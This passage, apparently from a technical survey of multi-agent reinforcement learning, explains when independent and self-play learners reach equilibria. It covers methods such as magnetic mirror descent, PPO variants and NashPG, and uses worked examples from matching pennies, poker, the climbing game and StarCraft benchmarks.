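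For POSGs without a potential, the best-known guarantee requires a coordinated algorithm. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin's *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) studies games that are weakly revealing, which means that different mixtures of hidden states produce noticeably different distributions of joint observations. Consider the sensor from the earlier example, which identifies the correct one of two rooms 85 per cent of the time. Its observation probabilities form the matrix

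$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose smallest singular value is 0.7. This number measures how revealing the observations are. It would be 0 for a sensor that was right only half the time, and such a game would not qualify.

The condition applies to what all players observe together. In many card games, the players' hands jointly reveal everything that matters, although each player sees only a part. A central algorithm can therefore pool the data, find the models of the game that fit it well, compute an equilibrium for an optimistic choice among them, and have the players play it. It needs polynomially many episodes when there are few players. But computing the equilibrium may be intractable, and an independent learner can neither pool observations nor choose policies for the others.

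The table summarises the positive results. "Best iterate" means that some joint policy during training is close to equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

| Game and method | What each learner observes | What converges | To what | Unmodified single-agent learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-move zero-sum game, no-regret rules | payoff of each of its own actions | average policy | Nash equilibrium | yes, if it has low regret |
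| Any one-move game, no-regret rules | payoff of each of its own actions | average of joint policies | coarse correlated equilibrium | yes, if it has low regret |
| Zero-sum stochastic game, policy gradient at two speeds | state, own actions and rewards | slow player's policy, on average over training | its equilibrium policy | nearly; needs unequal step sizes and forced exploration |
| Zero-sum stochastic game, fictitious play | state, both players' actions, own rewards | estimates of behaviour and values | Nash equilibrium | no |
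| Zero-sum stochastic game, decentralised Q-learning | state, own actions and rewards | last iterate | Nash equilibrium | no; adds a slower value estimate and smooth action choice |
| General-sum stochastic game, V-learning | state, own actions and rewards; shared random numbers afterwards | mixture of past policies | coarse correlated equilibrium; Nash if zero-sum | no |
| Discounted general-sum game, algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues | state and own action values, or own experience | average of joint policies | coarse correlated equilibrium | no |
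| Markov potential game, policy gradient | state, own actions and rewards | best iterate | Nash equilibrium | yes, with small steps and enough exploration |
| Partially observable potential game with separate hidden states | own observations, actions and rewards | best iterate | approximate Nash equilibrium | no |
| Partially observable potential game, method of Yang and Doan | own and shared information, exact advantages | best iterate | Nash equilibrium, up to an error from limited memory | nearly; needs shared information |
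| Weakly revealing POSG | a central algorithm sees everyone's observations and actions | average over training | Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | no |

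## Does self-play reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information?

For roughly a decade, most researchers believed that plain self-play fails in these games, because it cycles in matching pennies and did poorly in early experiments. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) trained PPO with default settings on two board games with hidden moves. They estimated exploitability by training a new opponent against each policy, and it did not reliably fall as training went from 1 million to 10 million steps. Many researchers therefore adapted game-theoretic algorithms that have convergence proofs, using neural networks for the parts too large to compute exactly. Since 2025, larger tests have shown that ordinary policy gradient methods can match or beat these algorithms if the training objective keeps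 the policies random enough.

### The methods built to replace it

Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a deep learning version of fictitious play, in 2016. In fictitious play, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in these games. Each NFSP player has one network that learns a best response by Q-learning and another that learns to imitate the average of those responses. The second network is the final policy. Perolat and colleagues note that NFSP kept two data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game it was solving.

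Double oracle keeps a growing list of policies. In each round it computes an equilibrium of the restricted game in which players can only choose from the list, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the list starts with "always rock". The best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to mix them equally, and no new policy can gain anything. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, finds each best response with deep reinforcement learning. This takes a lot of computation, because every addition means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and a large game can need many additions.

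Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), from 2007, keeps regret low at every history separately. It weights each history by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead there, which ensures that regret over the whole game also stays low. CFR and its variants are the standard choice for games small enough to go through in full. They are harder to use with sampled games, because the player must divide each result by the probability of its own earlier moves. Ten earlier choices with probability one half each multiply the result by 1,024, and neural networks learn poorly from such large, rare numbers. ESCHER, from 2023, avoids the division, but it collects data by choosing actions uniformly at random, which may seldom lead to the situations that matter.

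All these methods output a mixture of many policies, which is awkward to store or imitate with networks. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) instead changes the rewards so that the latest policy converges. It grew out of Perolat and colleagues' work on regularisation, which also inspired the method that led researchers to reconsider PPO.

### Magnetic mirror descent

That method is magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues introduced. At a single decision, MMD replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

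$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The three terms do different jobs:

- $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, q_t(a)$ is the average value of the policy's actions against the opponent's current policy, so it favours good actions.
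- $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$ pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is usually uniform. A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger pull.
- $\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$ penalises moving away from the current policy. A smaller $\eta$ means smaller steps.

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

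In matching pennies, suppose player 1 plays heads 80 per cent of the time and player 2 plays heads 70 per cent of the time. Heads is worth 0.4 to player 1 and tails −0.4. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no pull, one update raises player 1's probability of heads to 0.86. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 1$, the update lowers it to 0.77, even though heads is the better action. If player 2 never changed, player 1's probability of heads would settle at 0.69 with the pull and approach 1 without it.

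When both players have settled on such compromises against each other, they are at a quantal response equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a modified game where players also earn a bonus for randomness. Sokota and colleagues proved that if $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ measures how strongly one player's policy can affect the other's action values, two players who update simultaneously approach this equilibrium exponentially fast. Each update divides a measure of their distance to it by at least $1 + \alpha\eta$.

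The theorem covers games with one move, and longer games if the players adjust the probabilities of whole sequences of their own moves. A reinforcement learner instead uses estimated action values to update its action probabilities at each history. Sokota and colleagues did not prove that this version converges, but it did in all four small games they tested.

Rudolph and colleagues pointed out that MMD closely resembles PPO. With $K$ actions and a uniform magnet, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$ equals $\ln K$ minus the policy's entropy, so the pull is the same as an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$. PPO's clipping limits the size of each update, as the last term of MMD does. Sokota and colleagues built their deep learning version of MMD by modifying a PPO implementation. They tuned the pull and step size for MMD but left PPO at its defaults, and the entropy bonuses that work in these games are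 larger than those normally used with one agent. PPO's poor results in their tests may therefore be weak evidence of what it can do.

### How strong the pull must be

Matching pennies shows what the pull does to the spiral. As before, $x$ and $y$ are the differences between each player's probability of heads and one half. Suppose each player also pays a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac12 a x^2$ for player 1 and $\tfrac12 a y^2$ for player 2. The simultaneous updates become

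$$x' = x + \eta(4y - ax), \qquad y' = y - \eta(4x + ay),$$

and the mixed terms cancel again, leaving

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = \big[(1 - a\eta)^2 + 16\eta^2\big](x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.05$ and $a = 1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9425, so the players spiral inwards and halve their distance about every 23 steps. With $a = 0.2$, the factor is 1.0201, so they still spiral outwards, but more slowly than without a pull, when the factor is 1.04. At this step size, the pull $a$ must be greater than about 0.4 to stop the divergence.

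Smaller steps also help, but only if there is some pull. The factor expands to $1 - 2a\eta + (a^2 + 16)\eta^2$. The pull's main effect is proportional to $\eta$ and the outward drift from finite steps to $\eta^2$, so the pull outweighs the drift when $\eta$ is small enough. For $a = 0.2$, $\eta$ must be below about 0.025. The condition in Sokota and colleagues' theorem, which uses a slightly different update, would be $\eta \le a/16$, or 0.0125. An entropy bonus that is too small for the learning rate can therefore look useless, even though a larger bonus or a lower learning rate would make training converge.

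### The bias and how to remove it

A pull towards uniform play does not move the equilibrium of matching pennies, which is already uniform. Perolat and colleagues used a biased version in which player 1 wins 10 instead of 1 if both coins show tails. At equilibrium in this version, both players choose heads with probability $11/13$, or about 0.846. With the quadratic pull towards one half at strength $a = 1$, learning with small steps settles at a probability of heads of 0.818 for player 1 and 0.871 for player 2, where exploitability is about 0.05. With $a = 13$, player 1 ends up choosing heads half the time, and exploitability is about 0.35.

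One remedy is to weaken the pull gradually during training, but a weaker pull needs smaller steps, so the learning rate must also fall and training slows down. Perolat and colleagues studied a remedy that keeps the pull at the same strength. They solve the game with the pull, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Once the reference is an equilibrium, the pull no longer draws the players away from it.

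In the biased game with the quadratic pull, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $a/\sqrt{a^2 + 169}$. With $a = 1$, this factor is about 1/13, so the distance falls from 0.49 at uniform play to 0.038 after one round and 0.003 after two. With $a = 13$, 71 per cent of the distance remains after each round. A strong pull now slows convergence but no longer leaves a permanent error.

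Perolat and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information. The proof assumes continuous time and exact values. It also assumes that every equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability, but they conjectured that the procedure converges without this condition. They pull each player's policy toward the reference policy by changing the rewards. When a player picks an action more often than the reference policy does, its reward falls and the opponent's rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

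They also tested a neural network version on Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 histories at which a player must act. In this test, they weakened the pull over time instead of moving the reference. The best run reached an exploitability of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for NFSP. It kept a small pull to the end, and runs with a weaker pull could diverge.

### Seven algorithms on five large games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underrated PPO and similar methods. Researchers expected these methods to fail and had little incentive to tune them well. Many studies also compared algorithms by having them play one another, but the results are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Exact exploitability avoids that problem, but public code to compute it existed mainly for small games such as Leduc poker. The team wrote programs that compute it in about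 30 to 90 seconds for five much larger games.

In this version of liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making higher claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the other. The other games are noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex, in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. In the "phantom" and "dark" versions, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must pick another, or in the "abrupt" versions loses the turn.

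| Game | Histories at which a player must act | First player's average return at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

They compared seven algorithms: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains the policy and critic in separate phases. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random settings, with three seeds each and 10 million steps per run. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds so that lucky runs in the search would not inflate the final results. The 7,000 runs, 5,250 in the search and 1,750 in the final evaluation, took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

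PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall, with little difference between them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though some of its runs found an equilibrium of dark Hex. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. When the trained policies played each other, PPO, PPG and MMD again matched or beat the rest.

Rudolph and colleagues consider the question open. Four of their five games are similar. They tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not the many later variants, and their search may have missed good settings for some algorithms. Early experiments suggested that all seven algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking. The policy gradient methods may also have had an advantage, because their default entropy bonus came from Sokota and colleagues' work on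 the same kind of game.

These results do not contradict the theorems about cycling, because those theorems describe learning without an entropy bonus or a similar regularizer, and the successful methods all used one. The study shows that these methods get closer to equilibrium than the alternatives within a fixed budget, but it does not show that they converge.

### Noise from random policies

Even with a suitable pull, PPO's advantage estimates are noisier in these games than in most single-agent tasks. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) traces part of this noise to later random actions. Suppose both players are at the equilibrium of matching pennies, and a centralised critic sees the hidden coin and predicts expected returns perfectly. Player 1 lays down heads. The true advantage of this action is 0, because heads and tails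 are equally good against a random opponent. Player 2 then picks a face at random, and player 1 wins or loses 1. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO estimates the advantage as either 1 or −1, and a better critic would not remove this error. For a single agent, such noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more deterministic, but here it persists because the equilibrium policy is random.

Fan and Farina's solution is a critic that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the value of each action in each full state. The value of the state is the average over the acting player's policy, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s, a)$. The advantage estimate becomes

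$$A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) + \delta_t^+ + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}^+ + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}^+ + \dots,$$

$$\delta_t^+ = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t).$$

In the example, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ and $V(s_t)$ are both 0. When player 2 makes its choice, $Q$ already includes the result of that choice, so every $\delta^+$ is 0. The estimate is exactly 0 whichever player wins.

Fan and Farina proved that, with $\lambda = 1$, the average update has the correct direction even if the critic is wrong. They also proved that, whenever later random actions add noise, a sufficiently accurate critic of this kind gives a smaller error than PPO's usual estimate does with a perfect critic.

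Variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO) combines PPO with this estimator and a pull towards uniform play. On liar's dice, abrupt dark Hex and abrupt phantom noughts and crosses, its exploitability was more than 15 per cent lower than that of tuned versions of independent PPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG. Those baselines did better than they had in Rudolph and colleagues' study. The new estimator added only about 5 per cent to the computation required.

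Fan and Farina also trained VRPO on two games that are too large to compute exploitability exactly. One was Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. VRPO beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program, by an average of 0.152 points per deal over 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004. It had overtaken PerfectDou after about 40 per cent of the training PerfectDou received. The other game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which VRPO played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. It won 0.033 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, with an uncertainty of 0.019. Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. VRPO did not search during play and was not restricted to a precomputed set of bet sizes.

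A policy can beat one opponent and still be easy to exploit. Dou Dizhu has three players, so the guarantees of two-player zero-sum equilibria do not apply. VRPO is further from independent learning than PPO with separate critics, because its critic is centralised and its estimates use the other players' action probabilities.

### Moving the reference with networks

In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a moving reference policy to PPO. Each player's objective includes a penalty for differing from a frozen copy of its own policy, and the current policy replaces the copy at intervals. Their code differs from independent PPO by about 20 lines.

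NashPG was compared with MMD, NFSP, PSRO and R-NaD on seven games, with five random seeds each. In all but the smallest game, each method trained for 250,000 updates, and NashPG replaced its reference policy every 10,000 updates. In the four games where exploitability could be computed exactly, NashPG's was comparable to or lower than the other methods'. In three larger games, the methods played head to head. NashPG clearly beat MMD at hold'em, but its lead over MMD at liar's dice and Battleship was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of its advantage in those two games was over the older methods.

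Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the pull toward the reference on two small poker games. NashPG, R-NaD and MMD all reached their lowest exploitability at a medium strength. Training was unstable when the pull was too weak, as in matching pennies. A pull that was too strong moved MMD away from the equilibrium but mainly slowed NashPG and R-NaD. The same happens in the biased game, where a fixed reference adds bias and a moving one slows learning.

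Another experiment by Yu and colleagues helps explain R-NaD's weak results in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. R-NaD normally updates its policy with neural replicator dynamics, a less common rule. Yu and colleagues replaced this rule with PPO and kept the rest of the method. The new version did worse in some of the smallest games but much better in larger ones, where it closed most of the gap to NashPG. This suggests that R-NaD's moving reference works well and that its update rule limits its performance in large games.

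A uniform reference has another drawback when many actions are bad, because it keeps pulling the policy towards all of them. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, used a running average of the policy network's parameters as the reference. After each update, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current parameters $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1 - \tau)\,\bar\theta + \tau\,\theta.$$

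As the policy stops using a bad action, the action's probability under the reference gradually falls toward zero. Because the reference is an average, it also retains some of the strategies that the policy has recently cycled through, which makes the policy less likely to abandon them.

The experiments used three small games and two harder versions of each. One version lets players forfeit at every decision, and forfeiting is worse than any normal result. In the other, a player has to walk across a grid to the square that stands for its chosen action, and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. Most sequences of steps in that version lead to a forfeit.

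In ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, pulling the policy toward a moving reference worked about as well as pulling it toward a uniform one. In the grid version, EMAgnet, which uses the moving reference, converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a steadily weakening pull toward the uniform policy learned almost nothing for about 7 million. At first the pull was so strong that the agents kept wandering off course and forfeiting. By the time it was weak enough for them to walk reliably, it was too weak to keep them mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and they settled close to a single choice.

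EMAgnet had lower exploitability than the uniform pull in most of the nine games. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one, which supports the Generals.io team's decision to use averaged parameters in real matches. Maidment and colleagues do not prove convergence.

### What the proofs cover

The convergence proof in *NashPG* concerns an idealised method called iterative MMD. Each round exactly solves the game with the current reference, and the solution becomes the next reference. Yu and colleagues proved that every round brings the players strictly closer to equilibrium until they reach one. The method is impractical for large games because it works with probabilities over complete plans for the whole game.

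Unlike the version in the proof, the network version penalises differences at each history it visits rather than between complete plans, and it stops each round after a fixed number of updates. It may also break the proof's assumption that some equilibrium gives every complete plan a positive probability. A game with a forfeit option has no such equilibrium, because no sensible player ever forfeits. Yu and colleagues state that NashPG itself has no convergence guarantee.

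QFR, the algorithm in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024), is closer to what reinforcement learners do. It plays one game at a time with the current policies and updates only the histories reached. It never divides by the probability of a player's own earlier moves, so it avoids the huge numbers that cause problems in CFR. It weights each history, and the pull there, by the probability that play reaches it.

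Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, at least one policy among the first $T$ is close to the equilibrium of the game with the pull. A measure of the remaining distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Three conditions limit the result:

- Each player must keep exploring, so that every history has some minimum probability of coming up.
- Step sizes must be larger for later decisions than for earlier ones. The early policy then changes slowly while the later decisions adapt to it, much as the slow player does in two-speed policy gradient.
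- The method stores a separate policy for each history in a table, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

The pull leaves some exploitability in the original game, at most in proportion to its strength. Finding the good policy among the $T$ candidates also requires measuring exploitability regularly during training.

Liu and colleagues tested QFR on four small games using the same step size everywhere, instead of following their own rule for setting it. QFR had lower exploitability than sampled versions of CFR and MMD in all four games, although one other algorithm did slightly better than QFR on liar's dice. The rule may be stricter than necessary. The gap between theory and practice is wider for neural networks, and Fan and Farina note that none of PPO, MAPPO and VRPO has a general convergence theorem.

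### Scarce data and long games

The large comparisons assume that agents can easily play many games. When they can't, agents can learn a model of the game from real play and then practise inside it. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) does this with R-NaD and MMD, training the model on both players' actions and observations. A model trained on only one player's data cannot separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever someone plays paper, the model trained on both players' data learned the payoffs exactly, while the one-sided model's errors grew during training.

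Holeček and Lisý proved that play converges to a Nash equilibrium of the real game if the learned model has exactly the same structure as the real game and stays fixed, and R-NaD follows its ideal dynamics inside that model. In practice the model is imperfect and keeps changing, so the theorem does not cover the system they tested.

On phantom noughts and crosses, practising in the learned model let R-NaD reach its usual final exploitability with about a quarter of the real games. The method failed on Leduc poker with the default settings because the model never learned to represent the initial deal properly. Even after tuning, the model sometimes dealt two identical cards. Holeček and Lisý showed that the training objective itself can cause this failure, because when chance has many possible outcomes, a model that blurs them together can score better than a correct one.

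In long games, agents may also rarely reach the decisions that matter. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training episodes from positions in recorded games between competent players. With the same amount of computing, PPO with a pull then reached low exploitability in games that were much harder to explore.

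Hidden information makes this risky, because the recorded positions can change what a player should infer from an observation. In the earlier poker game, a third of bets at equilibrium are bluffs, and calling is worth 0. Suppose half of the bets that player 2 faces in training come from recordings in which player 1 never bluffed. Then only a sixth of all bets are bluffs, and calling is worth −0.5. Player 2 learns to always fold, and an opponent in the real game can exploit this by always bluffing.

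Lanier and colleagues reduce the problem by labeling each observation to show whether the episode began normally or from a recording. The network can then learn a separate strategy for normal games while reusing the skills it gained from the recorded positions. In real matches, the agents play with the label set to a normal start.

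## Do independent learners find good joint policies when they share a reward?

When agents share a reward, the theorem for potential games guarantees that small policy gradient steps bring them close to a Nash equilibrium at some point in training. That equilibrium can still be much worse than the best joint policy.

Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, proved that a simple kind of independent learner reaches an equilibrium, but in their experiments the equilibrium was not always the best one. Each agent remembers its last $m$ actions and rewards. It averages the rewards for each action in a random sample from this memory and plays the action with the highest average, apart from some exploration that fades over time. The agents converge to a deterministic equilibrium if the sample is small enough compared with the memory and if players can always reach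 such an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time.

In one test, two agents each chose among four actions. They earned 1 if both chose the first or both chose the fourth, 0.9 if both chose the second or both chose the third, and 0.75 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, the average reward settled at 0.975 because about a quarter of the runs ended at an equilibrium worth 0.9. The loss is small only because the equilibria have nearly equal rewards.

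### Noise from teammates

Suppose one of an agent's actions has earned 11, −30 and 0 equally often. If the environment's randomness caused these results, the action is worth −6.33 on average and the agent should avoid it. If a partner caused them by choosing at random among three actions, the agent's action could earn 11 every time once the partner settles on the right one. An independent learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this confusion between chance and a partner's exploration among the main theoretical limits of independent learning.

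An agent also has to work out how much of a common reward is due to its own actions, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose each member of a team either helps or rests, the team earns one point per helper, and everyone chooses at random. An agent adds 1 to the reward by helping. With four teammates, the others' choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent needs 8 trials of each action to estimate its own effect with a standard error of 0.5. With 100 teammates, the standard deviation is 5, and the agent needs 200 trials of each action for the same standard error.

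A centralised critic that predicts the team's return from the state cannot remove this noise, because the teammates have not yet acted when it makes its prediction. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from 2017, uses a critic that also takes everyone's actions as input. It compares the chosen action with the agent's other options while holding the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i}).$$

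In the helping example, the advantage is always 0.5 for helping and −0.5 for resting, whatever the others do.

Value decomposition, another approach, learns one value for the whole team, built from a separate value for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values, while QMIX allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. The team's estimated value is therefore maximised when each agent picks the action with its own highest value. Both methods need centralised training, and neither can represent a game in which an agent's preference between two actions depends on what its partner does.

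### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier published a small game in 1998 in which this dependence is severe. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice. One agent picks the row of the table, the other picks the column, and both receive the reward in that cell.

| | A | B | C | Row's average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
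| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

At the start of training, both agents act roughly at random. C is then the only row with a positive average reward, and it is also the best column (3.67, against −6.33 and −7.67 for the other two). Both agents therefore learn to play C and earn 5.

This is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can earn 6 by playing B when the column agent plays C. At first B is too risky, since the row agent loses 30 whenever the column agent plays A. B becomes the better row only when the column agent plays C more than 92 per cent of the time, assuming it splits the rest equally between A and B. Exploration usually fades during training, so the column agent eventually passes this threshold and the row agent switches to B.

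The column agent now earns 6 with C and could earn 7 with B. If the row agent still sometimes plays C, the column agent gains from switching to B only when the row agent plays B more than five sixths of the time. Both agents then play B and earn 7. This is an equilibrium, and learning stops 4 points below the best result.

To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to A at about the same time, since the reward drops from 7 to −30 if only one switches. If the partner divides its play between A and B, A is the best choice only when the partner plays A more than 73 per cent of the time. Occasional exploration is far too rare to reach that share. If the partner plays B but picks a random action a tenth of the time, trying A earns −27.6 on average, so more experience only gives an agent more evidence against A.

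Independent learners that share a reward can miss the best joint policy because of a problem called relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average result with a partner who is still exploring, so an action that is safe whatever the partner does looks better than one that is best only when the partner coordinates.

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained nine algorithms on the game, 30 times each. Each episode had 25 rounds, so the best possible return was 275, and earning 7 every round gave 175. Two methods in which a single learner picked both actions as a pair always reached 275. IPPO and MAPPO fell short of it. A method in which one central network had all the information but picked the two actions separately always ended at 175.

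MAPPO's centralised critic cannot help here because the game has no hidden information for it to use. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from choosing the actions separately. When agents randomise independently, raising the probability of (A, A), which yields 11, also raises the risk of (A, B), which yields −30. A learner that chooses both actions together can make (A, A) more likely without this added risk.

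As a remedy, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000 that agents be optimistic. Each agent judges an action by the best result it has ever produced, assuming that its partner will learn to do its part. In the climbing game, both agents would then choose A as soon as they had earned 11 once. Melo and Lopes note that this approach finds the best joint behaviour when the environment is deterministic. If rewards are random, agents can overvalue an action that was lucky once. For example, they would come to prefer an action that yields 20 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing over one that always yields 11.

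Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that learns more slowly from disappointing results than from good ones.

### Independent PPO in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of agents fights the game's built-in AI, and each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view. By 2020, most new methods for such tasks used centralised information in training, and QMIX was one of the strongest. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps at the hardest difficulty, tuning it lightly for each map. They compared some of its win rates with those another team had reported for MAPPO. The table gives median win rates after 10 million steps.

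| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor (6 units against 24) | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z (6 against 8) | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (8 against 9) | 90% | 80% |
| 3m (3 against 3) | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z (2 against 1) | 100% | 100% |

IPPO also beat QMIX on all five of these maps and was competitive with it on a few others. This surprised researchers, who had mostly given up on independent learning.

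Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed parts of IPPO on six maps to find out why it did so much better than earlier independent learners. Without clipping, it did poorly on all six. Clipping the policy updates was essential, while clipping the critic's updates helped only on some maps. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for the missing clipping. They think clipping prevents updates that would be disastrous while teammates are also changing their policies. The experiment does not isolate that effect, though, because clipping also helps when there is only one agent.

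They also suggest that relative overgeneralisation did not hold IPPO back because a battle lasts many steps, which may break one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. A unit that moves forward slightly too early can often step back, whereas an agent that plays A alone in the climbing game loses 30 immediately. But in a hunting task that penalised failed attempts to coordinate, IPPO did suffer from relative overgeneralisation, as did several value decomposition methods.

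MAPPO's poor results on the hardest maps turned out to be weak evidence against centralised critics. In 2022, Chao Yu and colleagues published a better-tuned version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, and MAPPO has since become a standard baseline alongside IPPO.

### How much a centralised critic adds

When both methods are properly tuned, MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, usually does better than IPPO, which doesn't, but often not by much. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained both on scenarios from seven benchmark suites, with ten random seeds and separate tuning for each scenario. Every agent had its own networks, unlike in the 2020 IPPO study. They compared the two methods in 32 scenarios, and the median difference in return favoured MAPPO in 29, though some of these differences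 were tiny. IPPO did better at the card game Hanabi, on one StarCraft-style map and in one cooking task.

Returns in these suites are on different scales, so the differences cannot be averaged. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. The agents are car radio transmitters that share four channels. Every millisecond, each agent picks a channel and a power level, and all agents receive the same reward for fast and complete transmissions. Scores are scaled so that random choices score 0 and a strong search method with full information scores 1. Each agent observes either the full state or only its own channel conditions and queue.

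| Agents | IPPO, full state | MAPPO, full state | IPPO, local view | MAPPO, local view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

When every agent observes the full state, a centralised critic adds no information, and the two methods perform equally well. When agents have only local views, MAPPO's lead grows from 0.01 to 0.03 as the team gets larger, though only the lead with 16 agents clearly exceeds the uncertainty across five runs. Tessera and colleagues found the opposite trend in StarCraft-style battles with varied teams, where MAPPO's advantage in return fell from 0.37 with 5 units to 0.33 with 10 and 0.15 with 20. Team size alone therefore does not predict how useful a centralised critic will be.

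The choice of learning algorithm mattered far more in the radio task. With 16 agents and local views, IPPO scored 0.84, independent deep Q-learning 0.55, and the hysteretic version of Q-learning 0.52. Wang and colleagues suggest outdated experience in Q-learning's replay buffer as one likely reason.

Some agents also learned worse policies when they had extra information, even though details about distant transmitters could in principle help them coordinate. With 16 agents, independent Q-learning scored 0.35 when each agent observed the full state. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside each agent's local view with zeros, keeping the input the same size, the score rose to 0.55. In the same test, IPPO improved from 0.81 to 0.83 and MAPPO from 0.82 to 0.87.

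Another benchmark, *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), supports the idea that a centralised critic helps when it has information that matters. It simulates battles in which each unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in three of eight scenarios, and in two of those, a unit's own view was enough to judge how the battle was going. In scenarios where enemies started out hidden, the centralised critic predicted returns much more accurately than the independent ones.

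### When teammates can replace one another

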